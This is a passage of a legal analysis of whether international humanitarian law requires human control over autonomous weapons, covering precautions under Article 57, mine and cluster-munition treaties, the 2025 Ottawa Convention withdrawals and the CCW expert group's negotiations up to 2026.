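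The military advantage is also harder to determine in advance. The study group holds that it must be tangible and cannot rest merely on hope or speculation. A commander may sometimes assess several strikes together. The ICRC gives the example of loitering munitions launched against enemy radars as part of a larger air attack on an air-defence system. The value of destroying each radar then depends on what it contributes to the whole attack, provided the attack is a finite event. Strikes without such a connection need separate assessments.

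Jensen, drawing on the Japanese scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, sees no legal bar to the weapon itself making the proportionality assessment. Proportionality is usually judged by the standard of a reasonable military commander, but Kurosaki argues that it is not intrinsically tied to commanders' judgement and could adapt to machines. Jensen also quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who argues that a system would need examples precisely labelled as proportionate or not to learn the rule, and that such labels almost cannot exist because the legal terms are vague, which leaves room for context and expert judgement.

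A user can often avoid the problem by planning for the worst case. If the munition can strike only inside a fenced military compound, and a strike at the busiest moment there would still be proportionate, the user doesn't need to reassess proportionality during the flight. If the search area includes a market street, the worst case may be unacceptable, and the user would then have to exclude the street or find another weapon. This method rules out some lawful strikes, since attacking a tank in the market street at four in the morning might be proportionate.

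### Cancelling or suspending

Under Article 57(2)(b), the attacker must call off or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm may be excessive. The user of a weapon without a communications link cannot do this. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac report that some states and experts infer from the clause a duty to supervise autonomous weapons and keep the ability to veto a strike. Others object that this would make "fire and forget" missiles, which armed forces have long used, potentially unlawful.

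Jensen accepts that some attacks, such as a missile launch or a cannon shot, cannot be called off once they have begun. Yet he also writes that all autonomous weapon systems "must have the capacity to cancel or suspend an attack", based on evidence that comes from outside or that the system develops itself. A munition without a radio link could meet that condition if it examined the target vehicle again during its dive and turned away when the match failed, but not if it could no longer turn away after the first match.

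The ICRC says that designers need to give the user a way to monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time. It says weapons without this must have an effective means of destroying or neutralising themselves, and a back-up that switches them off once they no longer serve their military purpose. The ICRC therefore prefers that the user be able to deactivate the weapon, but does not treat the lack of this ability as unlawful in every case.

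A party that disables its own power to cancel an attack does not obviously breach the duty to cancel. That duty arises when something "becomes apparent", so on a literal reading it may never arise if no one is watching. Similarly, a driver who sets out without brakes cannot stop at the first red light, and the fault lies mainly in having set out.

The clause can arguably be read more widely. The ICRC describes the duty as continuing throughout the attack, and infers that instructions issued beforehand are not sufficient precautions on their own. A party that deliberately made itself unable to learn that an attack should be cancelled would defeat the clause's purpose. The treaty text of the clause also lacks the word "feasible", which appears in the clauses on verification and the choice of means. Read strictly, it would put an attacker in breach whenever someone saw a mistake coming and could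 not prevent it, as when a gun crew notice a school bus after firing. It is hard to believe that states agreed to this. The customary rule avoids this result by requiring an attacker to do everything feasible to cancel the attack.

The better view is that the breach, if there is one, falls under the choice of means. A commander who switches off a working link for no military reason has discarded a feasible precaution at the moment of launch. If the enemy jams the link in mid-flight, the commander has not discarded a precaution, but should have considered the risk of jamming when deciding to launch. Treating the breach as a matter of the choice of means also makes it easier to prove in the test case, because nobody has to show that a reason to cancel ever arose.

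### Warnings and the choice between targets

An attacker must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. Jensen's article does not discuss this duty separately, although the ICRC says an autonomous weapon may make it impossible to perform. A user who does not know which building or vehicle the weapon will hit cannot telephone the people inside, but can still drop leaflets over the whole search area telling people to stay off the roads until evening.

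A warning of this kind is cruder, and it may be ineffective if people have no other way to fetch water or reach a hospital. Civilians who stay keep their protection, and the study group found no legal basis for the contrary view. The attacker still owes them every other precaution, and therefore may not use an unsupervised munition as if the search area were empty merely because leaflets told everyone to leave.

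Finally, where several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one that can be attacked with the least danger to civilians. The user of a munition that dives at the first object matching its target profile gives up this choice. If one radar stands beside a clinic and another on a bare hill, the munition may destroy the one beside the clinic because it finds that one first. The user can keep the choice by limiting the search area to the hill.

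### When limits can replace recall

The following figures are illustrative and describe no real weapon. Ten munitions search an area for six hours, looking for enemy armoured vehicles. During that time 2,000 civilian vehicles pass at a steady rate, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false match, which leads to a strike unless an operator vetoes it. If *N* vehicles pass, *p* is the chance of a false match and *v* is the share of false matches that an operator vetoes, then

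expected mistaken strikes = *Np*(1 − *v*)

chance of at least one = 1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *v*)]^*N*

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the munitions do not run out. If there is an operator, they veto 80 per cent of false matches.

| Search | Civilian vehicles passing | Expected mistaken strikes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours, no operator | 2,000 | 2.0 | 86% |
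| Six hours, with operator | 2,000 | 0.4 | 33% |
| One hour, no operator | About 333 | 0.33 | 28% |
| One hour, with operator | About 333 | 0.07 | 6% |

An unsupervised search shorter than about 72 minutes produces fewer expected mistakes than a supervised search of six hours, though at one hour the difference is slight. On these assumptions, recall is not always necessary to protect civilians, because a time limit set by a person before launch can protect them just as much.

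The comparison leaves out the commander's military aim. If enemy vehicles also arrive at a steady rate, a one-hour search meets only a sixth of them, and running six such searches to meet the rest would bring the expected number of mistaken strikes back to two. The time limit reduces the number of vehicles of both kinds that the munitions encounter, while the operator reduces the number of mistakes for each enemy vehicle struck. A short search is therefore a good substitute for the operator when the commander knows roughly when the enemy will come. If reconnaissance indicates that the armoured column will be on the road between five and six in the morning, searching for the other five hours adds to the danger to civilians without any military benefit.

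How well limits work also depends on the forecast of civilian traffic. Suppose a bridge collapses elsewhere and 3,000 civilian vehicles take this road during the single hour. The unsupervised munitions would make three mistaken strikes on average. An operator with the same veto rate would reduce that to 0.6, and one who saw the traffic and called off the whole search could prevent nearly all of them. Recall is most valuable against events that nobody planned for. It is less valuable if the operator has two seconds for each decision, because an 80 per cent veto rate may then be optimistic.

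Errors may not be independent. If one model of delivery lorry causes most of the false matches, a convoy of those lorries could produce several strikes within minutes. An operator who recognised the model after the first alert might stop all the strikes.

None of these percentages separates a lawful launch from an unlawful one. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, criticise the habit of treating the certainty that the law requires as a fixed threshold above which the attacker is "certain enough". An 86 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle would be hard to defend in almost any circumstances, and might make the attack indiscriminate or disproportionate even without considering Article 57. A 28 per cent chance might be defensible if the column was about to overrun a town, but not if it was driving to a repair depot.

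Article 57 also requires *all* feasible precautions, so a commander may not always be free to choose an operator or a time limit instead of using both. If both are feasible, the last row of the table is the relevant standard, and the commander needs a reason for accepting 28 per cent when 6 per cent was achievable. The claim about recall holds only in a narrower form, in which a party must keep the power to recall a weapon where doing so is feasible and would reduce the expected harm to civilians.

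### Missed precautions that hurt nobody

Suppose the commander in the example used the unsupervised munitions for six hours, although a working operator's link was available, and by luck struck no civilians. On the figures above, the chance of striking none is about 14%. The wording of Article 57 still favours finding a breach, because it tells attackers what they must do before and during an attack and does not make the duty depend on the result. The study group calls constant care an obligation of conduct that requires due diligence to reduce risk. It also judges feasibility on the information available at the time, not in hindsight. Since a bad outcome therefore cannot turn a careful attack into a breach, a careless attack should not be excused because it happened to harm no civilians.

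Authority for the opposing view is less direct. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac describe a group of states and experts who see IHL as concerned only with effects. On this view, a force may use any combination of people and machines as long as the anticipated or actual effects are not unlawful. The lucky launch would not be a breach if only actual effects counted, but anticipated effects count too, and two mistaken strikes were to be expected here. To clear the commander, a supporter of this approach would have to ignore the anticipated effects or argue that the expected harm was lawful because it was proportionate. Proportionality would not be enough, because the duty to minimise civilian harm applies even to a proportionate attack.

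The effects-based approach is more persuasive when no harm was likely. The clause on means and methods requires precautions "with a view to avoiding" or minimising incidental civilian harm. A recall link would not reduce the expected harm over a desert where no civilians could reasonably be expected, so leaving it out is hardly a failure to minimise. The duty to verify is stricter because it concerns what the target is. A commander who launches at an unidentified vehicle in the same desert, without using an available reconnaissance drone overhead, has failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, even if the vehicle proves to be a tank.

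## Treaties on mines and other weapons that act after their user has left

Under Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, whether an attack is lawful depends on its facts, so the same launch may be lawful over a desert and unlawful over a busy road. A weapons treaty can instead forbid the release of a certain kind of weapon, whatever it hits. States have written several such rules for mines, which explode after the people who laid them have left. The ICRC regards mines that explode on contact with a person or object as "rudimentary autonomous weapons", and the oldest treaty on such mines expressly mentions control.

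### The 1907 convention on sea mines

Russia and Japan used naval mines on a large scale in their war of 1904–5. A contact mine explodes when any ship strikes it, whether a battleship or a fishing boat. The historian Richard Dunley recounts in *Mines* that these mines sank many enemy warships but also neutral merchant ships, and that some broke loose and drifted down the coast of China. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1907, the Chinese delegation said that mines had killed between five and six hundred Chinese civilians, although China had been neutral. Britain pushed for a complete ban, but Germany and the United States opposed it, and the conference adopted only restrictions.

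Those restrictions are in the *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). Article 1 forbids parties:

- to lay unanchored contact mines, unless these become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them";
- to lay anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings; and
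- to use torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their target.

A party breaks these rules by laying the mine or using the torpedo. If a crew drops a drifting mine with no disarming device and a storm carries it onto an empty beach, the crew has breached Article 1 even though the mine damaged nothing. The breach does not depend on whether laying a mine is an attack, what harm the crew expected or which precautions were feasible.

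However, the crew breaches the convention by laying a mine without the disarming device, not by giving up control of it. Article 1 allows the crew to drop a mine that disarms itself after 50 minutes and sail away. During that time nobody can steer or recall the mine, and it will sink a ferry as readily as a destroyer. The convention therefore permits a complete loss of control as long as it is short. A similar rule for loitering munitions would probably permit the one in the test case, which flew for an hour, provided its warhead disarmed itself when the power ran out.

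Anchored mines have no fixed time limit. Article 3 requires "every possible precaution" for the security of peaceful shipping, and the parties must do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If the mines "cease to be under surveillance", the party that laid them must notify shipowners of the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. The drafters evidently expected navies to leave anchored mines unwatched, so they required this warning. After the war, each party must remove the mines it laid.

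The compromises in the 1907 convention left large gaps. In the preamble, the parties conceded that it was "impossible to forbid" contact mines at the time. Article 2 bans mining an enemy's coast and ports with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, so it does not cover a navy that has any other purpose as well. Article 6 required states that lacked compliant mines to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", but set no deadline. Under Article 7, the convention applies only if every belligerent is a party, so it can stop binding all the others when a single non-party enters the war. The parties also promised to revisit the subject within seven years or at a third peace conference, but the First World War broke out before that conference could meet.

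Even these limited rules soon broke down in 1914. According to Dunley, Germany used mines from the start with little regard for neutral ships. The British prime minister, Herbert Asquith, had called the mine "a hellish device", yet by October he had ordered its use on a vast scale. Dunley writes that almost all of the British public considered mines illegal and unethical because they acted on their own. This is some evidence that people already believed in a duty of control, but public opinion does not make customary law, and the states at The Hague had declined to accept a ban.

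### Sea mines that need no contact

Many modern naval mines, known as influence mines, respond to a ship's magnetic field, its noise or the change in water pressure as it passes. Letts points out in *Beyond Hague VIII* (2014) that the 1907 convention, read strictly, does not cover them. No later treaty deals directly with naval mine warfare. An influence mine can discriminate better than a contact mine if its designers tune it to the signature of one class of warship, but it still explodes without any human decision about the ship.

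Letts, a former legal officer in the Australian navy, takes principles that apply to naval mines more broadly from the *San Remo Manual*, a restatement of the law of naval warfare by a group of experts. Under these principles, belligerents must use mines only for a legitimate military purpose, give notice of minefields and record where they are. They must also "retain some control over mines they have deployed", or be able to make a mine safe if they lose that control. The International Court of Justice has supported the duty to warn shipping, including in its *Corfu Channel* and *Nicaragua* judgments.

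A navy can comply with the principle on retaining control by fitting a mechanism that makes a stray mine safe, without keeping any power to decide which ship the mine strikes. This alternative gives the principle a different effect from the independent-duty view, though the two sound alike. "Some control" over a moored mine may mean only keeping it in a known place.

Letts also shows that the general rules on attacks are hard to apply to weapons that act long after they are deployed. Under Article 49(3) of Additional Protocol I, the Protocol's rules protecting civilians from attacks apply to war at sea only where it may affect civilians on land. The rules on aiming a torpedo at another vessel therefore come from custom, and Letts thinks it is unclear how much of Article 57 is customary. A duty to cancel an attack would be especially hard to apply to a mine laid weeks earlier. He finds no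 clear answer to whether a navy must keep reassessing the need for a minefield after laying it.

The *San Remo Manual* treats laying mines as an attack, and the 1987 commentary on the Protocols treats laying landmines the same way. Both support the ICRC's position that an attack with an autonomous weapon can begin before anything triggers it. Letts is more hesitant, because a navy may lay mines to keep everyone out of an area, without directing them at any particular ship.

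### Fences or timers on land

States first regulated landmines in detail in 1980, in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. They soon found that protocol inadequate and tightened it in Amended Protocol II (1996). The amended version covers mines on land, including those that block beaches and river crossings, but excludes anti-ship mines. It also applies in civil wars. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs explains in *CCW Amended Protocol II* that these rules regulate landmines without banning them.

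Under the protocol, troops who lay anti-personnel mines by hand must generally either put them in a marked area that military personnel monitor and that is fenced or otherwise closed to civilians, or use mines that destroy themselves and have a back-up that deactivates any that fail. Anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must have both the self-destruct mechanism and the back-up, since no one can fence the area before the mines land.

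The first option is the closest any of these treaties comes to a rule against giving up control. If the mines have no timers, the troops must clear them before abandoning the area, unless they hand it over to another state's forces that accept responsibility for it. A unit that abandons a live, unguarded minefield for its own convenience is therefore in breach as soon as it leaves, even if no civilian ever walks there. The protocol excuses a party that cannot comply because enemy action has forced it out of the area.

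However, the troops must control only the area, not each explosion. A sentry watching the fence does not decide which soldier steps on a mine and may be unable to prevent it. The sentry's job is to keep civilians out, which limits the mines' effects, but the mines still explode without anyone choosing the victim.

The second option allows the troops to leave. General IHL sets no maximum failure rate for a weapon, but the technical annex to the protocol sets one for these devices. No more than 10 per cent of the mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days of being laid, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. A unit could lay 1,000 such mines and leave, knowing that up to 100 might still be intact after a month. The drafters accepted that risk so that troops would not have to guard the mines.

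The rule requiring a fence or a timer does not apply to anti-vehicle mines. Users of these mines must take precautions, record where they lay them and clear them once active hostilities end. The protocol requires anti-vehicle mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to have a self-destruction or similar mechanism only to the extent feasible.

### A ban that depends on who sets off the mine

Most states thought that fences and timers did too little to protect civilians from anti-personnel mines. In 1997 they adopted the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (the Ottawa Convention), whose parties undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, produce, stockpile or transfer these mines. A party can therefore breach the convention by stockpiling mines, even if it never lays them.

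The ban covers mines that are designed to explode at the "presence, proximity or contact of a person" and can injure or kill, according to the treaty definition reproduced in Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mine*. An ICRC guide to the treaty explains that the victim sets off an anti-personnel mine, whereas a soldier has to aim and fire most other weapons.

Suppose two soldiers place identical explosive charges beside a path, one triggered by a tripwire and the other by a switch that the soldier operates by cable from a trench. The explosions would be the same, but only the tripwire version is an anti-personnel mine under the convention, because the soldier with the switch decides when to fire and at whom. No other rule in these treaties depends so much on a human decision at the moment of the strike.

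The convention is also stricter than the earlier treaties about mines with short lifespans. A mine that destroys itself after four hours is still illegal for the parties if a person's step can set it off. Defenders of the independent-duty view can therefore point out that in 1997 states rejected the idea that a short lifespan makes up for the missing human decision.

Anti-vehicle mines weaken that argument. The convention does not cover mines designed to be set off by vehicles, even those with anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tampers with the mine. An anti-vehicle mine may lie in the ground for years, and the person who buried it has no more control over which vehicle sets it off than the user of a tripwire has over which person does. If states had objected to the missing human decision as such, they would have had the same reason to ban both. The ICRC attributes the difference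 to concern for people, noting that several weapons treaties protect people more strongly than objects. Even so, the distinction protects people imperfectly, since a bus full of passengers can set off an anti-vehicle mine.

### Submunitions that find their own targets

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area, and some of these often fail to explode on landing. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans cluster munitions, but its definition excludes some weapons that avoid the worst effects. To be excluded, a weapon must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be able to "detect and engage a single target object", and have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features.

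Some artillery shells release two submunitions above an area that the gunners have chosen. As each submunition falls, its sensors scan the ground, and it fires at a vehicle that matches its target profile, without a person picking the vehicle. The ICRC lists sensor-fused munitions of this kind among the autonomous weapons already in use. Under the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, the ability to find a target without human help is one of the conditions for exemption from the ban, because a submunition that seeks out one vehicle is less likely to kill people across a whole field.

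The states that wanted to keep cluster munitions argued for restrictions based on reliability, such as a failure rate below 1 per cent, according to an introduction to the convention published by the United Nations. Supporters of a ban answered that perfect test conditions rarely recur in combat, where crews fire in haste and submunitions land in trees or soft soil. The final text relies on design features instead of a failure rate.

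### Human Rights Watch's argument from precedent

In 2018 Human Rights Watch used the older treaties to support a ban on weapons without meaningful human control. In *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, its senior researcher Bonnie Docherty argued that the law has "a history of banning weapons over which there is no human control". She read the one-hour rule of 1907 as a sign that states considered sea mines unacceptably dangerous without such control. She saw a similar pattern in the 1997 convention, which bans mines that the victim sets off but not those that an operator detonates. She also cited biological and chemical weapons, which states banned largely because an attacker can choose the target and timing of the release but cannot stop the substance from spreading.

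The argument has force because, in each case, states adopted specific rules for a weapon that kept acting after its user had left, rather than relying on the general rules on distinction and precautions. The landmine rules of 1980 also became stricter in 1996 and again in 1997, as states found that partial restrictions failed.

Docherty's account of the 1907 convention is less accurate. She says it covered all sea mines unless they became harmless within an hour, but that condition applies only to unanchored mines. A navy could lawfully leave an anchored mine live for months, provided the mine disarmed itself on breaking loose and the navy took the required precautions. Her examples also involve different kinds of control. A person who lays a mine gives up the choice of target, while a person who releases a pathogen loses control of its effects. A rule based on both examples would have to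 specify which kind of control matters.

Docherty concluded that states "should ban" such weapons, and she offered the treaties as a model. Supporters of the independent-duty view claim that the duty already exists, so they would have to show that the treaties apply a general rule that also binds states when they use weapons no treaty mentions. If such a rule explained the treaties, we would expect them to forbid the weapons in the table whose targets no person chooses and allow the others.

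| Weapon | Does a person choose each target? | Rule in the treaty that deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting contact mine that stays live for a day | No | Forbidden (1907) |
| Drifting contact mine that disarms itself within an hour | No | Allowed |
| Anchored contact mine that disarms itself on breaking loose | No | Allowed, with precautions |
| Anti-personnel mine with a tripwire | No | Forbidden (1997) |
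| The same charge with a soldier at the switch | Yes | Outside the 1997 ban |
| Anti-vehicle mine | No | Allowed, with precautions (1996) |
| Submunition that detects a single vehicle and meets the other conditions | No | Outside the 2008 ban |

The treaties allow four of the six weapons whose targets no person chooses. Under them, a weapon's legality usually depends on whether the user has limited the danger in advance, by time, place or type of target. This pattern fits the breach-at-launch view much better. The 1997 ban is the main exception, since it forbids even short-lived mines in places where no civilian is likely to go.

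Another reply is that a special treaty may show that no general rule existed. If IHL had already forbidden every weapon that acts without a human decision, the delegates in 1907 would not have declared a ban on contact mines impossible, and those in 1997 would have had less to negotiate. This inference is not conclusive, because states also write treaties to restate or clarify their existing obligations, as they did with parts of Additional Protocol I. But the ICRC, which favours strict limits on autonomous weapons, says that states have used weapons treaties to restrict weapons that general IHL did not absolutely prohibit. A treaty ban is therefore weak evidence of a wider rule unless states said that they were applying one.

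### The withdrawals and the claim of custom

The 1997 convention would support the independent-duty view more strongly if its ban had become customary law, because that would show that states generally accept at least one prohibition based on the absence of a human decision. Recent withdrawals from the convention have made it harder to argue that the ban is customary.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) reports that five states gave notice of withdrawal from the mine ban convention in 2025: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later. All five states cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the convention. The convention still had 162 parties in December 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Lithuania had also left the cluster munitions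 treaty on 6 March 2025, according to the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Mine Convention Withdrawals*.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under Article 20 a withdrawal does not take effect while the state is fighting a war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead. Abramson reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) that the other parties rejected this in December 2025, affirming that the treaty does not allow suspension. They told Ukraine that it still had a legal obligation. They expressed "regret" about the other five states' withdrawals and spoke of a setback, which reads more like disappointment with a lawful choice.

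Article 20 also provides that withdrawal does not change a state's duties under other rules of international law. If the ban were part of customary law, the five states would still be bound by it after leaving. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), Duncan Hollis, a law professor at Temple University, considers the argument for a customary ban difficult to sustain. Wide membership alone does not prove that states outside a treaty accept its rules, and China, Russia, the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea all stayed out. According to the Lieber Institute's *Déjà Vu*, even the ICRC has identified customary limits on the use of anti-personnel mines but has not said that their use is unlawful in itself.

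The claim that the ban is customary law was therefore weak before any state left the treaty. The withdrawals also suggest that the departing states do not consider the ban customary, since they would have had little reason to leave if they thought it would still bind them. Delval and Rogers note in *Legality and Reality* (2026) that these states reaffirmed their commitment to IHL in their notifications, which suggests that they see no conflict between IHL and mines set off by their victims. Five departures do not outweigh more than 160 remaining parties, and all five states are in one region facing an unusual threat. But a new custom needs the support of the states most affected by it, and several of those have now withdrawn.

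American practice had offered some support for a norm that reaches beyond the treaty's members. The United States never joined, but Abramson writes that it had refrained from using mines that the convention bans, apart from one incident in Afghanistan in 2002. On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that would lift geographical limits on their use and let combatant commanders decide where to deploy mines with a limited lifespan.

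Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, two lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry, argue in the Lieber Institute's *What Is Left After Leaving Ottawa?* (2025) that the ban on anti-personnel mines was always "a choice, not a general rule". Their government has an interest in that conclusion, but the practice of states outside the treaty supports it. They add that the five departing states are still parties to the CCW's mines protocol, which restricts the mines rather than banning them. A Finnish unit may now bury anti-personnel mines along a border road in wartime. If those mines have no timers, the unit must still fence and watch the field, and it breaks the law if it walks away.

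## What states say the law requires

The mine treaties bind only the states that join them, and none contains a general duty to keep control of weapons. A duty binding every state would have to come from customary law or a shared reading of the existing rules. Both depend on what states do and what they say the law is. Much of what they have said about autonomous weapons comes from talks in Geneva under the CCW, the convention to which the 1996 mines protocol belongs.

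### How a duty of control could become custom

Customary international law requires both state practice and the acceptance of that practice as law, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on identifying custom, the practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be universal. The International Court of Justice held in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases in 1969 that it should include the practice of states whose interests are specially affected. For autonomous weapons, these presumably include the states that build and use them, and arguably also those on whose territory the weapons strike.

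Suppose two navies each station an operator beside every automatic gun. The first does so because a gun once fired on one of the navy's own helicopters, and the second because its lawyers believe IHL forbids leaving the gun unattended. Only the second navy's conduct helps show that customary law requires an operator.

An official document may set out a policy the government has chosen rather than what it believes the law requires. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, in the January 2023 version, is policy. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It separately requires users to comply with the law of war. The department can rewrite the directive on its own authority, and in the American view,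 removing the phrase about human judgment would not change what IHL requires.

The department's law of war manual is a better source than the directive for the American view of the law. It states that the duties of distinction and proportionality fall on people, and that the law does not require a weapon to make legal determinations. So a commander must judge whether using the weapon is lawful, but the manual does not say that this requires a person to approve each target. Even perfect compliance with the directive would therefore be weak evidence of a customary duty.

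### What the CCW talks produced

The parties to the CCW held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group works by consensus, so one objecting state can block a text. Every participant must therefore be able to accept the agreed wording, but states often accept a phrase because each can read it in its own way.

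In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, which affirm that IHL applies fully to such weapons and that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on their use, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Under the principles, interaction between humans and machines, which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, "should" ensure compliance with the law. The group's report of the same year was firmer, describing human judgement as essential to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. In 2022, 70 states said in a joint statement at the United Nations that people need to exert appropriate control, judgement and involvement to ensure compliance with international law and human accountability.

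In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, developed these elements through successive drafts. According to the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed to ensure" that the use of these weapons and its effects comply with international law, especially IHL. Elliot Winter's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, published in Jurist, quotes the same words from the chair's summary of April 2026.

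The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The Korean magazine 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) also reported the loss of wording on human control and protection. But at a preparatory meeting the following week, in den Bosch still listed a requirement of control and human judgement among the agreed elements, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Italy said that people exercise this control "directly or indirectly".

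The report's description of the weapons it covers excludes a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack decide on the specific target and the timing. In a United Nations transcript, the chair explains that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A class of targets from which the system selects does not qualify. The description therefore covers the loitering munition in the test case, which was sent to look for any enemy armoured vehicle. This does not make the munition unlawful, because the description only determines which weapons the elements apply to.

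### Whether "needed to ensure" creates a duty

The formula in the rolling text is worded so that control is a means of complying with IHL. On this reading, the breach-at-launch view, a user breaches IHL by giving up control if the user cannot meet the rules on distinction, proportionality or precautions without it, but not otherwise. Similarly, a driver who cannot see the road without glasses breaches the duty to drive safely by setting out without them, even if no separate rule requires glasses.

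A defender of the independent-duty view can answer that the formula has no exceptions, even for weapons used away from towns. If every lawful use requires some human judgement and control, a launch without any would always be unlawful, and it would matter little whether the requirement was called a means or a duty.

That answer is sound, but "context-appropriate" does not specify how much control is needed or when. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked states whether compliance with IHL always required direct control or oversight while the weapon selects and engages targets. The alternative he offered was that, in some systems or situations, people could exercise control more indirectly, for instance beforehand. If the alternative is right, a commander who studied the target profile, the area and the traffic before launching the munition may have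 exercised all the control the context required.

The wording around the formula also suggests that human control is a means of complying with the law. The rolling text uses "It is prohibited" for inherently indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians, and "must" for ensuring individual accountability. It uses only "should" for the measures that put human judgement and control into effect, although the drafters could have written that states must keep control of every weapon.

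Earlier drafts came closer to an independent duty. According to Digital Watch, the November 2024 draft had a separate ban on systems that operate without human control and judgement. The December 2025 version has no such ban. This shows that states had a direct formulation before them and moved to a more qualified one, but it does not prove that they rejected the idea, since drafters may merge or trade away a clause for many reasons. Acheson (2026) notes in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that the chair also moved human judgement and control from the part on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. This makes control more prominent as a requirement of a future instrument, but it makes the text less useful as evidence that the requirement already exists.

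The measures in the rolling text would not forbid the test-case launch merely because nobody could recall the munition. Under the text, states should ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" has a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it. A munition that disarmed itself when its battery ran out would qualify. States should also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and have a human assess the legal obligations. A careful commander can do all of this before launch. A munition that rewrote its own mission parameters in flight would be harder to reconcile with the text, because states should prevent significant changes of that kind from being made without human intervention.

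The rolling text prohibits using these weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances. This clause fits the breach-at-launch view better than any other part of the text, although it does not mention control. In August 2026 the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the clause and described it as reflecting the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. By November the ICRC was listing a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons among the points that had wide support but were missing from the final text. An omission from a non-binding report does not alter Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I. At the preparatory meeting Panama insisted that nobody could read the elements as conflicting with the existing prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

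### Where the main military powers stand

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control is an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, but that each state should decide on the forms and methods of control. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and expected these weapons to help considerably with compliance. A duty that each state defines for itself would be very hard to breach, so the statement offers little support for the independent-duty view.

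At the same meeting the United States praised the group for explaining "the necessity for control and human judgment in upholding compliance with IHL". It wanted more work on how the existing rules apply and what states should do to comply with them. In a working paper of 4 November, it then argued for a non-binding instrument, which states could update as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that proper use of autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians.

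The United Kingdom's policy resembles the independent-duty view more than its diplomacy does. In a 2022 policy on military artificial intelligence, its Ministry of Defence opposed systems that operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their life cycle. The policy concerns British conduct, and the ministry did not present it as a rule binding other states. In a working paper for the CCW, the United Kingdom (2025) credited the rolling text with much of the progress in the talks. In a statement the following September, it called for a new mandate with broad support but did not say whether the result should be binding.

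China has gone further than the others in describing a weapon that it would prohibit. In a 2022 working paper it called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed their basic characteristics. They are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout the process, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can evolve by learning beyond what people expect. The ban appears to apply only to weapons with all five characteristics. If so, it would not cover most weapons without a recall link, including the test-case munition, which does not learn and may well discriminate. In September 2026 China supported further development of rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to all.

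Israel, the United States and Russia opposed binding rules at the November conference, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International. Opposition to a treaty does not by itself show how a government reads current law. A state may oppose one because it believes no duty of control exists, because it believes existing duties are enough, or because it fears how a future court would interpret new wording.

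Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group that wanted a treaty. Austria told the preparatory meeting that humans "must always remain in control" of autonomous weapons, and in the next sentence said that states needed legal clarity. It did not explain whether "must" described the law or the aim of the negotiations. A year earlier, in September 2025, Brazil had spoken for 42 countries that already considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

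### The Seventh Review Conference

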